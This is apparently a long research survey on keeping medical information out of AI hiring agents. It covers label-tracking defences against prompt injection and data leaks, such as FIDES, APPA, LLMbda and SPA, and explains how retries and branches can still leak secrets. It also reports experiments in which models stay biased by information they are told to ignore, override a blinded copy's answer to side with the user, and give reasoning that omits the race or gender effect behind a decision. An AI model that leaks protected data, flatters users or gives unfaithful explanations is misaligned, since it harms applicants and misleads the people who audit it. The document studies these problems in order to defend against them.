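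When a task depends on the contents of hidden text, FIDES sends the text to a second model that has no tools and can be restricted to answers of a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The label on the answer records its form as well as its source, so a rule can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text. For example, the main model needs only a yes or no from the second model to find out whether an inbox contains a meeting request. The second model then extracts the date and names into another hidden variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without seeing its contents.

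With label checks on, none of the planted attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES, after the researchers discounted cases that the benchmark misjudged. None succeeded against the plain agent with the same checks either, but the hidden variables helped FIDES complete more tasks than that agent, about 8 percentage points more with GPT-4o and 16 points more with the reasoning model o1.

The evaluation provides only indirect evidence for a hiring barrier. It hid data because the data was untrusted, never because it was confidential, and it left out the mechanism that forces the second model's answers into a fixed form.

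FIDES also guarantees only explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy prevents an agent from copying restricted data into places where it should not go, but the agent could still reveal a medical fact through which tools it calls, or in what order. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after a confidential read. That restriction would make an office assistant nearly useless, but it is close to what the law requires of a hiring pipeline before the offer, when an agent that has read the medical file should have no further part in the ranking.

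Another way to reduce the overblocking is to measure influence instead of assuming it. *GIF* (Storek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates an upper limit on how much information passes from a stretch of input to a model's output, from how the output responds to small changes in that input. It reports near-perfect detection on tests for prompt injection and privacy leaks. An employer would still have to choose how much influence is small enough to ignore, and even a very small influence could decide a close ranking.

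### APPA: conditions on past events and disposable branches

A refusal from a label checker often leaves the agent stuck because the label that caused the refusal never goes away. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that follows a refusal with a list of permitted ways to proceed. It is the closest of these systems to a staged barrier because its rules can refer to past events as well as labels.

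APPA labels the agent's session with who may read its contents and how far to trust them. It also keeps an append-only log of completed events. Each tool has a contract that specifies how its result changes the label, which events it adds to the log when it succeeds, and what must be true before it runs. These preconditions can require that an event has already happened (`prior`) or that it has not (`no_prior`).

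APPA checks every call twice. Before the call, it works out what the label would be afterwards and tests the rules against that label. In the paper's example, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer in one step. A checker that looked only at the current label would approve the call, because the agent has not read anything confidential yet. APPA adds the ledger's label first and blocks the call before anything is read or sent. After a call, APPA checks the actual result before the model sees it, since a tool may return more than its contract declares. This second check could catch an old medical form returned by a background search.

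When APPA blocks a call, the remedy depends on the reason. If a required event is missing, the agent can complete it. If the data may not go to a recipient, a registered program can remove the restricted parts, or an authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, can approve that exact call only. Reading more data never helps, because it can only tighten the label. If an event forbidden by a `no_prior` condition has already happened, only a waiver that the company registered in advance will let the call through.

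If reading an item would restrict the rest of the session, the agent can read it in a disposable branch. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its current label. The agent reads the restricted item there and returns an answer in a form fixed beforehand. APPA then discards the branch's transcript, but events inside the branch still go into the shared log, so an agent cannot open a file in a branch and then proceed as if nobody had opened it.

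Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes across several systems and control versions, using three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Half the episodes added a system prompt that encouraged the model to take shortcuts and follow instructions embedded in what it read. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that used APPA with its protections on. In this configuration, APPA completed 64.2 to 76.7 percent of tasks on AgentThreatBench, an existing security benchmark, and 87 to 91 percent on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows that the researchers wrote. With the protections off, attacks succeeded in 30 to 38 percent of the Bench-Corp episodes.

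The 1,320 episodes are not independent, because they repeat only 44 task designs. If they were, zero successful attacks would put the true success rate below about 0.23 percent with 95 percent confidence. Bench-Corp was also designed to exercise APPA's own features, which probably inflates APPA's completion rate. The comparison that removes those features is more informative. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion on Bench-Corp fell from 88 percent to 56.5 percent without branches, and to 35 percent when the agent could no longer carry out the suggested ways forward. No attacks succeeded in either case, so the blocking alone kept the data safe.

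One Bench-Corp task closely resembles a hiring barrier. In a "blind promotion review", the agent must use three candidates' personnel files to rank them on their performance scores, without including gender, ethnicity or age, and email the top two to a promotion board. The task tests the removal of demographic details. Kravchenko and colleagues report only totals for the whole benchmark, not a completion rate for this task. APPA ran it 30 times with protections on. No Bench-Corp episode registered an attack, so none of those 30 runs broke the task's security checks.

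The benchmark checks the agent's actions, such as the email it sent, but does not rerun the review with a candidate's age or ethnicity changed. Even a perfect score would therefore leave open the main question of whether those attributes affect the ranking.

### The dispatcher rules as tool conditions

Conditions like APPA's can express most of the sequence in the Americans with Disabilities Act. The rules below illustrate this for the dispatcher job, but nobody has tested them.

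| Tool | Condition before the call | Event recorded on success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the background check | None | Background check finished |
| Make a firm offer | Background check finished, and medical file not yet read | Firm offer made |
| Read the medical file | Firm offer made | Medical file read |
| Change a test score or reference rating | Medical file not yet read | Score changed |

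If the medical agent asks for the file before the log contains a firm offer, the program refuses without opening the file and reports which event is missing. The early request reveals nothing from the file, and the agent waits for the offer.

The program also blocks the offer agent from making a firm offer while the background check is still running. The agent can try again once the check is finished. This rule would have stopped American Airlines in *Leonel*.

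An early medical read is much harder to recover from. Suppose someone in human resources approves an exception, and an agent opens the medical file before the offer. The program will then permanently refuse every offer on that application. The applicant would suffer for the company's mistake, so the company needs a waiver that hands the decision to someone who has not seen the medical file, such as a blinded copy, which is a fresh run of the same model given only the redacted file.

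The last rule applies after the offer. Once the medical file is open, the program blocks any agent from lowering the applicant's test score, so the company cannot disguise a medical rejection as one based on a poor test result.

If the log records events by person, a medical read from the applicant's attempt two years ago would bar the company from ever offering her a job. If it records them by application, the old read no longer counts, but the label on any surviving note must keep that note out of the ranking. Opening the doctor's letter about extra test time needs its own event name, because if it counted as reading the medical file, the company could not hire anyone who asked for an accommodation.

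These rules also cover less than the law does, because they restrict reading data but not collecting it. They would not stop the company from asking health questions too early. The log shows only that a tool reported success, so an agent could run an empty search, record the background check as finished, and then make an offer that is not "real" in the EEOC's sense.

### How much a fixed-form answer can reveal

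A branch that may return only a fixed set of answers can still leak, but the leak has a limit. If there are k possible answers, the answer A can carry at most log₂ k bits about the medical file M:

I(M; A) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ k

The first step holds because an answer cannot carry more information than its uncertainty. The second holds because k outcomes are most uncertain when they are equally likely. A yes or no carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among 0, 25, 50 or 100 percent extra test time carries at most 2 bits. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to about 6.7 bits.

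The count has to include every outcome that the rest of the pipeline can observe. If a yes-or-no branch can also fail, and the main agent can see that it failed, there are three outcomes and the limit rises to about 1.6 bits. Timing can leak more information, and APPA's guarantees don't cover it. Across n branches, the limit is n × log₂ k bits, so ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 kinds of file.

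Even a one-bit answer may reveal too much across a medical barrier. In the earlier example, the uncertainty about whether an applicant had the condition was 0.469 bits, and an accurate answer to "Does she have the condition?" removes all of it. Limiting the form of the answer protects the rest of her file, such as her medications and her doctor's name, but not the most important fact, whether she has the condition. The company also has to choose a question whose answer is safe for the recipient to know.

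Kravchenko and colleagues likewise note that checking an answer against one of APPA's fixed forms does not make it public or true. The answer keeps its restricted label unless the company's policy explicitly releases it, and a manipulated branch can still pick a false answer from the list.

### Proofs that cover every program

FIDES proves its guarantee for one way of running an agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* defines a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and its proof covers every program written in that language, including programs that get new code from a model and then run it. A program can copy the current conversation, read restricted data in the copy, and then discard the copy, so programmers can build branches like APPA's themselves.

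The researchers wrote the language partly in response to leaks they found in CaMeL, an earlier system in which one model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives. Hiring offers an easy example of one of these leaks. Suppose a program sets a flag called "clear" to yes, then changes it to no if the medical file mentions a health condition. CaMeL adds a medical label only when the program makes that change. For a healthy applicant, the flag stays yes and unlabelled, so it can be sent to anyone, even though it reveals that the file mentions no health condition.

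LLMbda prevents this by stopping the program whenever it tries to change an unlabelled value in a step that depends on restricted data. The program would therefore stop for the applicant with epilepsy and finish for a healthy one, which itself leaks one bit. The main theorem allows for this leak because it states a form of noninterference that ignores differences in whether a program finishes. For programs that always finish, it becomes full noninterference. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

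The paper shows that when some runs do not finish, the statistical distance between the distributions of results for two medical records is at most the average of their failure rates. If the program fails in 2 percent of runs with one record and 4 percent with the other, the distance is at most 3 percent. In hiring, though, a stopped program is visible because the application stalls. An employer would have to count a stopped run as an output and make sure that runs stop equally often whatever the medical record contains.

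Retries make leaks worse. CaMeL runs its checks inside an ordinary loop that restarts the program after a failure and doesn't track labels. An attacker can learn one bit of a secret from each failure and repeat until they have all of it. LLMbda moves the loop inside its language. Its test agent, Randori, tries its program on artificial data until it works, and only then runs it on the real accounts.

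When no attack was present, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed the task in 75 percent of AgentDojo's banking runs, compared with 37.5 percent for CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's own program had explicitly marked those contents as trusted.

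Another approach is to reject an unsafe program before it starts. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes its actions as a program in Haskell, a language that checks how the parts of a program fit together before running it. In one example, an agent may add only entries with a "trusted" type to a bibliography, and only the function that fetches entries from an approved database can create that type. A hiring version could require an offer receipt to open the medical file, and let only the offer function create receipts. Agents that the program starts must follow the same rules or stricter ones. As with LLMbda, the guarantee holds only if the whole system is written in the language, including the code that handles retries.

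### Memory, outside services and databases

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a system built for agents that keep information between requests. With such agents, a label that disappears at the end of a session would not protect a medical note left over from the applicant's earlier application. For each request, a model writes the whole plan before any tool runs, and a separate program checks every step against the labels. The check also covers indirect effects, so if a step runs only when the medical file mentions a condition, that step inherits the medical label.

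SPA stores each result with its label. A later planner sees a description of the result but not its contents, and retrieving the contents restores the old label. That would keep the two-year-old note away from the ranking. The description could still reveal too much, especially if an entry is called "result of neurological examination". Even a neutral description would reveal that the applicant had reached the medical stage before.

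Turning on label checks cut SPA's completion rate from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on a version that spreads each task over several requests. Most of the drop came from rules about untrusted data, and a medical barrier might not need those rules. The security benefit is hard to judge from these tests, because attacks succeeded in only 0.4 percent of runs on the ordinary tasks even without the checks. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their own evaluation partly for this reason, after its attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna failed in all 160 unprotected runs on office tasks.

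Labels can also get lost when data leaves the company and comes back. If the medical agent sends a form to an outside benefits service, and the background agent later queries the same service, the reply may contain the form without its label. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs what each outside service has received. For example, if an airline receives a traveller's passport number at check-in, the system treats everything the airline later sends back as possibly containing that number. The system blocked every disclosure attack in the paper's tests and reduced task completion by at most 10 percent.

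A database can enforce some of the rules, whichever agent sends the query. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes a prototype, FlowGuard, that rewrites each query to include the rule. One rule in the paper lets a user's status change only from "Created" to "Verified". The same pattern could let an application move to "Offered" only from "Background check finished". Another rule in the paper drops any row of a public report that combines fewer than three people, which would stop an agent from learning one applicant's health from an average over that applicant alone.

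FlowGuard can respond to a violation by dropping the offending rows or by cancelling the whole query with an error. Dropping the rows seems safer for a medical file, because the agent could infer from an error that a withheld file exists. A query that matches no file would not cause an error. In early tests, FlowGuard slowed most queries very little. It covers only what happens inside the database, so another system has to track where the information goes once an agent has read a row.

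### Labels, tools and releases that someone has to get right

All these guarantees depend on correct labels, and most of the systems assign labels by source. A cover letter that mentions epilepsy arrives through the same upload form as every other cover letter, so it gets an ordinary label and the screening agent may read it. Something would have to read the letter first to catch the mention, and the barrier would then be only as reliable as that reader. Costa and colleagues avoided this difficulty in the FIDES evaluation by marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real employer has no such list of attacks.

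Every tool call must also pass through the checking program. Microsoft has added experimental label tracking to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but it does not yet cover all tools or work with servers other than GitHub's. APPA treats results from a tool with no declared label as unknown, and blocks any later sensitive call that depends on them unless an approved step can supply the label. This works only for tools whose calls pass through APPA. If a recruiter pastes a medical note into a chat with the screening agent, the note may arrive as ordinary text from a trusted user.

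The steps that release information need at least as much scrutiny. After the offer, the medical agent might be allowed to return only "fit", "fit with accommodation" or "not fit". It could answer "not fit" merely because the applicant has epilepsy. That would probably be illegal, but the answer would still pass every check on its format. Before the offer, the eleven-month gap in her résumé carries an ordinary label, so nothing in these systems stops the screening agent from guessing the reason for it.

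## Experiments on whether a model can disregard what it has read

Label tracking lets the screening agent read an ordinary cover letter, even one that mentions epilepsy. The easiest remedy is to add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to ignore anything about health. Researchers have mostly tested such instructions with race and gender, not medical information, but the task is the same. The model has to make the decision it would have made without reading something that is still in its context window.

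### How far a model lands from its own blinded answer

People are bad at reconstructing what they would have thought before they learned a fact. Researchers can't make a recruiter unlearn the fact to check, but they can rerun a model without it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) used such reruns to measure how well a model ignores race and gender.

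The researchers used 65 short scenarios that each call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. A yes is always good for the person. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, making 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they". The wording was otherwise identical. The older dataset they adapted was much less consistent, describing 60-year-old military recruits as "young", "old" or "elderly" depending on their race and gender.

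The two models were GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Instead of counting yeses, Christian and Mazor measured how strongly each model leaned toward yes. Before a model produces a word, it gives every candidate word a score called a logit. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two words:

logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

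A difference of 0 means yes and no are equally likely, and a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for yes. The distance in the table below is the average absolute change in this number between a prompt that mentions race and gender and its blinded version.

| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about race or gender (default) | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
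| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blinded answers, and asking directly for the blinded answer moved them furthest. For the last row, the researchers put a correctly redacted scenario into the conversation and told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. Its answers were still further from the blinded ones than with no instruction, so a company gains little by adding a redacted résumé to a context window that already contains the full one.

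These numbers are hard to translate into decisions because the effect of a shift depends on the blinded answer. If that answer is an even 50 percent, a shift of 1.34 toward yes raises the probability of yes to 79 percent, and a shift of 3.85 raises it to 98 percent. But if the model was already 99.3 percent sure of yes, a shift of 3.85 toward yes raises the probability only to 99.99 percent. A large average distance can therefore occur with few changed decisions.

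### Why group bias fell while the distance rose

Christian and Mazor also estimated how much more favorable the answers were for some groups than for others. The three simple instructions reduced these differences but did not remove them, although Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of the instructions. Both models still favored Black people. With the redacted version in the conversation, neither model showed a significant group difference, but the distance was nearly three times the default for Qwen and nearly twice the default for GPT-4.1.

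The two measures can diverge because a model can treat all groups alike and still be wrong about all of them. Suppose a model's blinded answer to a loan application is 0. With race visible, it answers +1 for Black applicants and −1 for white ones, so the gap between groups is 2 and the distance from the blinded answer is 1. When told to ignore race, it answers +4 for everyone, which closes the gap but increases the distance to 4. Something like this happened in the experiment, where telling both models to ignore race and gender pushed them toward yes.

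Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in a group average. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 logits by default. When it tried to estimate the answer it would give without knowing the person's gender, it favored women by 1.95 logits. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports a similar overcorrection in fiction. Most models told not to reveal a secret word wrote stories that drifted toward it. For example, "lighthouse" led to a spiral staircase and a great lens. When told to actively hide the word, they steered away from it, which was also detectable.

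Distance is the more relevant measure for an information barrier because it is closer to noninterference. Only some cover letters mention an illness. If an instruction to ignore health makes the agent more generous or harsher toward those letters, the agent treats the applicants who wrote them differently from otherwise identical applicants who mentioned no illness. Comparing applicants with two different illnesses would miss this.

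Some of the extra distance may come from the wording of the instructions and not from race or gender. There were only 65 blinded prompts, one for each scenario, so the researchers compared answers to several differently worded instructions with answers to a single plain question. Running each instruction on the blinded scenarios as well would separate the two effects. The default distances don't have this problem, and they show that GPT-4.1 and Qwen did not disregard race and gender on their own.

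### Asking a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh run of the same model and returns the answer. A model could use it to create a blinded copy of itself by passing on the scenario without race or gender. They did not instruct the models to do this.

When the prompt gave no instruction about bias, Qwen never used the tool and GPT-4.1 used it 3 percent of the time. When the models were told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24 percent. When they were asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, Qwen used it 8 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 35 percent. Both models almost never used it when told not to discriminate. An employer that wants a blinded copy should therefore have an ordinary program start it every time.

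The models' own redactions were also incomplete. When told to ignore the person's race or gender, or to imagine not knowing it, GPT-4.1 never stated either outright, but it left in gendered pronouns in 33 percent of calls under the first instruction and 18 percent under the second. Qwen left them in 78 and 65 percent of calls, respectively, and stated the person's race in 7 to 8 percent and gender in 10 to 16 percent. Sometimes a model sent the copy the scenario without the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

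To test the method without these mistakes, the researchers did the redaction themselves and showed each model its blinded copy's answer. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded answer than their default answers were, and no significant group bias remained. That result depends on a correct redaction, which the models often failed to produce on their own.

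A second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. It used 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing over dishes. The model always read both sides' accounts in full, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Qwen's support for a position rose by 16.10 logits when the user held it, and GPT-4.1's by 9.34. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and disfavored the user's position by 5.94 logits.

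In this experiment, the blinded copy saw neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Qwen overrode the copy's answer in 15 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 21 percent. Both models did so more often when the copy had sided against the user (11 percent versus 6 for Qwen, and 24 versus 17 for GPT-4.1). Qwen's overall rate is higher than both of these rates, so the averages presumably cover different sets of conditions. The overrides left some sycophancy, though much less than with instructions alone.

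Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic, because they saw an unbiased answer and rejected it. That may read too much into the overrides. They show that knowing which side was the user's still affected the final answer, but they would look the same if the model had no intention of flattering anyone. In either case, a model that has read the full file should not make the final decision. In the dispatcher pipeline, the blinded copy's score should go directly into the ranking.

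### Instructions that work in one setting and fail in another

Earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could nearly eliminate race and gender bias in résumé screening. Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, then made the task more like real hiring. They used 111 information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked models whether to offer an interview. They averaged the results over four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

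In the simple version, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Then the researchers added Meta's name, a job location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same four instructions in place, the race gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

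The bias always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. It was about as large after the researchers deleted a likely cause, the language about diversity on Meta's page. A company's location or culture should not change how a model treats a candidate's name, but an instruction that passes a test on short prompts may fail once someone in human resources pastes in a paragraph about the company.

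Removing the names did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks tested anonymized résumés with one added line that named a college alumni group. Models favored members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The gaps were up to 7.6 points across this test and another with strict selection. Colleges differ in more than race, but suppressing the models' internal representation of race shrank the gap, which suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race.

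Even for a single model, the effect of an instruction can depend on the task. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studied models that grade text and can see a score from an earlier round, much like an offer agent that finds an old rating in its notes. A low earlier score, chosen at random, pulled down the new scores of seven out of eight models. On a summary graded from 0 to 5, the low score reduced GPT-4.1's grade by 0.43 points, and by 0.46 when the prompt told the model to disregard earlier scores. But the same warning seemed to work when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. Without the warning, a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76 to 68 percent. With the warning, its accuracy was 74 percent whether or not the label was there.

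Models do disregard some irrelevant facts. *Judge AI* (2026) compares language models with human judges deciding the same kind of case, and finds that legally irrelevant sympathy influenced the judges but not the models. So the failures above mean that an employer can't tell in advance which facts in the context window will affect a decision, not that all of them will.

### Stated reasoning that leaves out the bias

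The reasoning that a model writes before it answers may not reveal a breach. Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second model to search the reasoning of models whose decisions were biased, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name changed. Its reasoning again never mentioned race or gender, and gave ordinary professional grounds for both decisions.

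Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on the same source of résumés and got a more mixed result. They varied one attribute at a time and counted an effect as hidden if the model cited the attribute in no more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision changed. Several models had hidden race effects of about 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring. In many other cases, the model cited race or gender as a factor. Claude Sonnet 4 either cited race or had a hidden race effect, depending on how the researchers signalled race. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore expose some breaches, but an explanation that doesn't mention the protected information is only weak evidence that the information had no effect.

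### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks got much better results by changing what happens inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts such as gender often correspond to a direction in that space, so that activations for texts about men lie further along it than those for texts about women.

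Their method, affine concept editing, first finds this direction. The researchers ran the model on a set of synthetic texts and averaged the activations separately for two groups, such as texts about Black people and texts about white people. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each component by its usual spread, which keeps a few very large components from dominating. They scaled the result to length one to get the direction u. They then calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along u.

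When the model later reads a résumé, the program adjusts every activation v:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is how far the activation lies along the direction. If one group averages 2 and the other averages 6, the midpoint is 4. The program would then move a name's activation from 5.5 to 4 along the direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. It would also move the activations for everything else the model reads to 4. The program does this for race and gender, at every word and in every layer. Moving activations to zero is simpler, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

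In the realistic hiring tests, editing brought the bias of four open-weight models to under 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually under 1. It also worked on the college résumés, even though the directions came from unrelated texts. For most models, editing only slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, while the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7.

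The method needs access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot normally use it. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders. A medical barrier would need a direction for epilepsy, or for illness in general, and one direction might not cover everything from a diagnosis to a request for extra test time. The edit removes only what lies along the chosen direction, so other traces of the concept may survive.

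Later work supports internal editing but also shows its limits. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a related technique against dialect bias in six models. It beat prompting on every measure of bias, though on one measure bias fell by only 7 to 21 percent. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that edits learned on one task significantly reduced the effect of race in seven of eight combinations of edit and dataset. Most of the improvement was in the direct effect of race, and little was in the effect that passes through correlated features. This is less encouraging than the college result, because proxies work through those features.

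### Knowledge from training

A blinded copy starts with an empty context window but keeps everything the model learned in training. If the training data included a newspaper article about an applicant's epilepsy, her name alone might prompt the copy to recall her condition.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction can suppress this kind of knowledge. They asked nine models to forecast events using only what was known before January 2023. Some events happened before the models' training data ended, so the models could have learned the outcomes. Others happened later. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap in accuracy between the two sets. The gap was larger for models trained to reason at length, although almost 99 percent of their written reasoning contained no forbidden facts.

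Harder questions do not seem to explain the gap. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, had an average error score of 0.136 on questions from late 2024. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204 on the same questions. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. The two models did about equally well on events that neither could have known about.

*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) proposes hiding the names instead. A program consistently replaces each name with a code, such as Gene_088. It sends the coded and original data to a model in separate, fresh sessions and compares the results. When Claude ranked 100 genes as possible drug targets for colorectal cancer, it placed the well-known cancer gene KRAS first under its real name and fifth under its code. Claude justified the first-place ranking by citing the gene's "proven therapeutic tractability via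 covalent RAS inhibitors", although the data contained nothing about such drugs.

Across four cancers, hiding the names changed 16 percent of the entries in the top-20 lists. Both versions contained the same number of targets with approved drugs. In a similar test on large American companies, an average of 7 of the 20 recommended stocks changed. The names mattered most when the data did not clearly separate the candidates, so in hiring they would have the most influence on close decisions.

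The percentages probably overstate the effect of names, because Cuccarese did not compare two coded runs to see how much the rankings differ by chance. The cancer test used one run per condition. The stock test gives somewhat stronger evidence, because some companies moved in the same direction in most of its five runs. All the tests used Claude.

Cuccarese recommends hiding names when the data is enough to decide on, when the model is likely to know much more about some names than others, and when someone will act on the result. Hiding them makes no sense if the task, such as summarizing research, depends on the model's background knowledge. It also fails if the remaining details identify the subject, as they would for a smartphone company worth $3 trillion.

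Hiding too much can make the judgment worse. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predict credit rating downgrades. All the downgrades in the main test came after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized them. The model predicted better from the original transcripts than from versions with names, numbers and other details hidden. More than half of the loss arose because the model judged the same passage differently without its context. For example, a layoff of 10,000 people means something different at a failing retailer than at a profitable technology company.

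An applicant's name is irrelevant to whether she can dispatch trucks, so a company can hide it with almost no downside. Former employers and dates of work are harder to hide because they describe her experience. If one of those employers was an epilepsy charity, that entry is both evidence of relevant experience and a proxy for her health.

### How far the results apply to current models

Most of these experiments used models that are now at least one generation old, and the details may not hold for newer ones. Even the direction of a bias can change. In the résumé tests of *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), OpenAI's models favored white candidates in 2023, slightly favored Black candidates in 2024, and showed no gap in 2026. The distances for GPT-4.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model are therefore poor estimates for GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

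The best evidence on current models comes from role-play. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as game characters who had missed something the model could read, such as a conversation out of earshot. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, so that lucky guesses would cancel out. Across 11 open-weight models, characters revealed unheard speech 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. In most cases the models could correctly say that the character had not heard it.

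The strongest commercial models did far better. In the main tests, the rate was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol and 5.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when a character's file merely omitted the language being spoken, but its rate fell to 3 when it reasoned for longer. Current models can evidently keep a stated boundary much more reliably than older or smaller ones.

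That result is reassuring for an employer worried that an agent will disclose a diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether the diagnosis affects a score. For the commercial models, Zhang measured only what the characters said. In four open-weight models that also chose where a character should search, changing the hidden fact shifted the choice by 49 to 63 points. None of these experiments measures how much a current commercial model's decision differs from the one it would make without seeing the hidden information.

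Good behavior also depended on the prompt's layout. Changing the format of the scene and the question raised the rate from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, though GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at or below 1. In Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, rearranging how the prompt recorded the scene alone raised the rate from 0 to 62. An employer that relies on an instruction would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model or the template.

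Withholding the text was more dependable. When Zhang gave the open-weight models only what the character could observe, the average rate across four kinds of hidden information fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the hidden facts no longer affected where the characters searched. A program did the filtering using records that correctly marked what each character could perceive, and cover letters don't come with such records.

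## Audits of what models infer from the information that remains

A blinded copy doesn't receive the medical file, but it does receive the rest of the application, parts of which may point to an illness. Researchers test for this kind of inference with résumé audits, a method they took from field experiments on human employers. Most audits cover race and gender. A few cover disabilities that the applicant has declared, and hardly any seem to cover illnesses that a model would have to infer.

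### How a résumé audit works

A researcher makes two copies of an application that differ only in one cue, such as the name at the top, and asks the model whether to interview each candidate. A single pair shows very little, but over thousands of pairs, the gap between the two selection rates estimates the effect of the cue.

For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, researchers took about 6,000 real job postings and made four pairs of candidate profiles for each. One profile in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both profiles the same answer in about 94 percent of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs only the white name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did. The gap is therefore:

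(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Only the 1,396 pairs with different answers provide evidence about the gap. If names made no difference, those pairs would split roughly 698 to 698, and chance would rarely move either number by more than about 40. A company that tested only 200 pairs would expect about 12 with different answers, split perhaps 8 to 4. Chance could easily produce that split, so small in-house tests will miss gaps of this size.

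The researchers also used settings that made the models' answers as repeatable as possible. At ordinary settings, an auditor would have to measure how much a model's answers to the same file vary between runs.

An audit's conclusions depend on the cue that differs between the two files. If the files differ in a ticked disability box, a gap in the results means that the model used that answer. If they differ in a hobby, a gap means only that the model reacted to the hobby, either because it guessed the candidate's gender or perhaps because it considered the hobby useful for the job. A separate test, such as asking the model to name the candidate's gender, can show that it is able to make the guess, but doesn't prove that the guess caused the gap.

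### What a declined disability question gives away

Job applications often ask whether the applicant has a disability and let them decline to answer. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested how this answer affects which candidate a language model picks. Each prompt described three candidates with the same name, gender and race, and similar qualifications. One had answered yes, one no, and one "I do not want to answer". The model had to pick one for a job. The 16 occupations ranged from cashier to software developer, and all were in fields where people with and without disabilities have similar employment rates.

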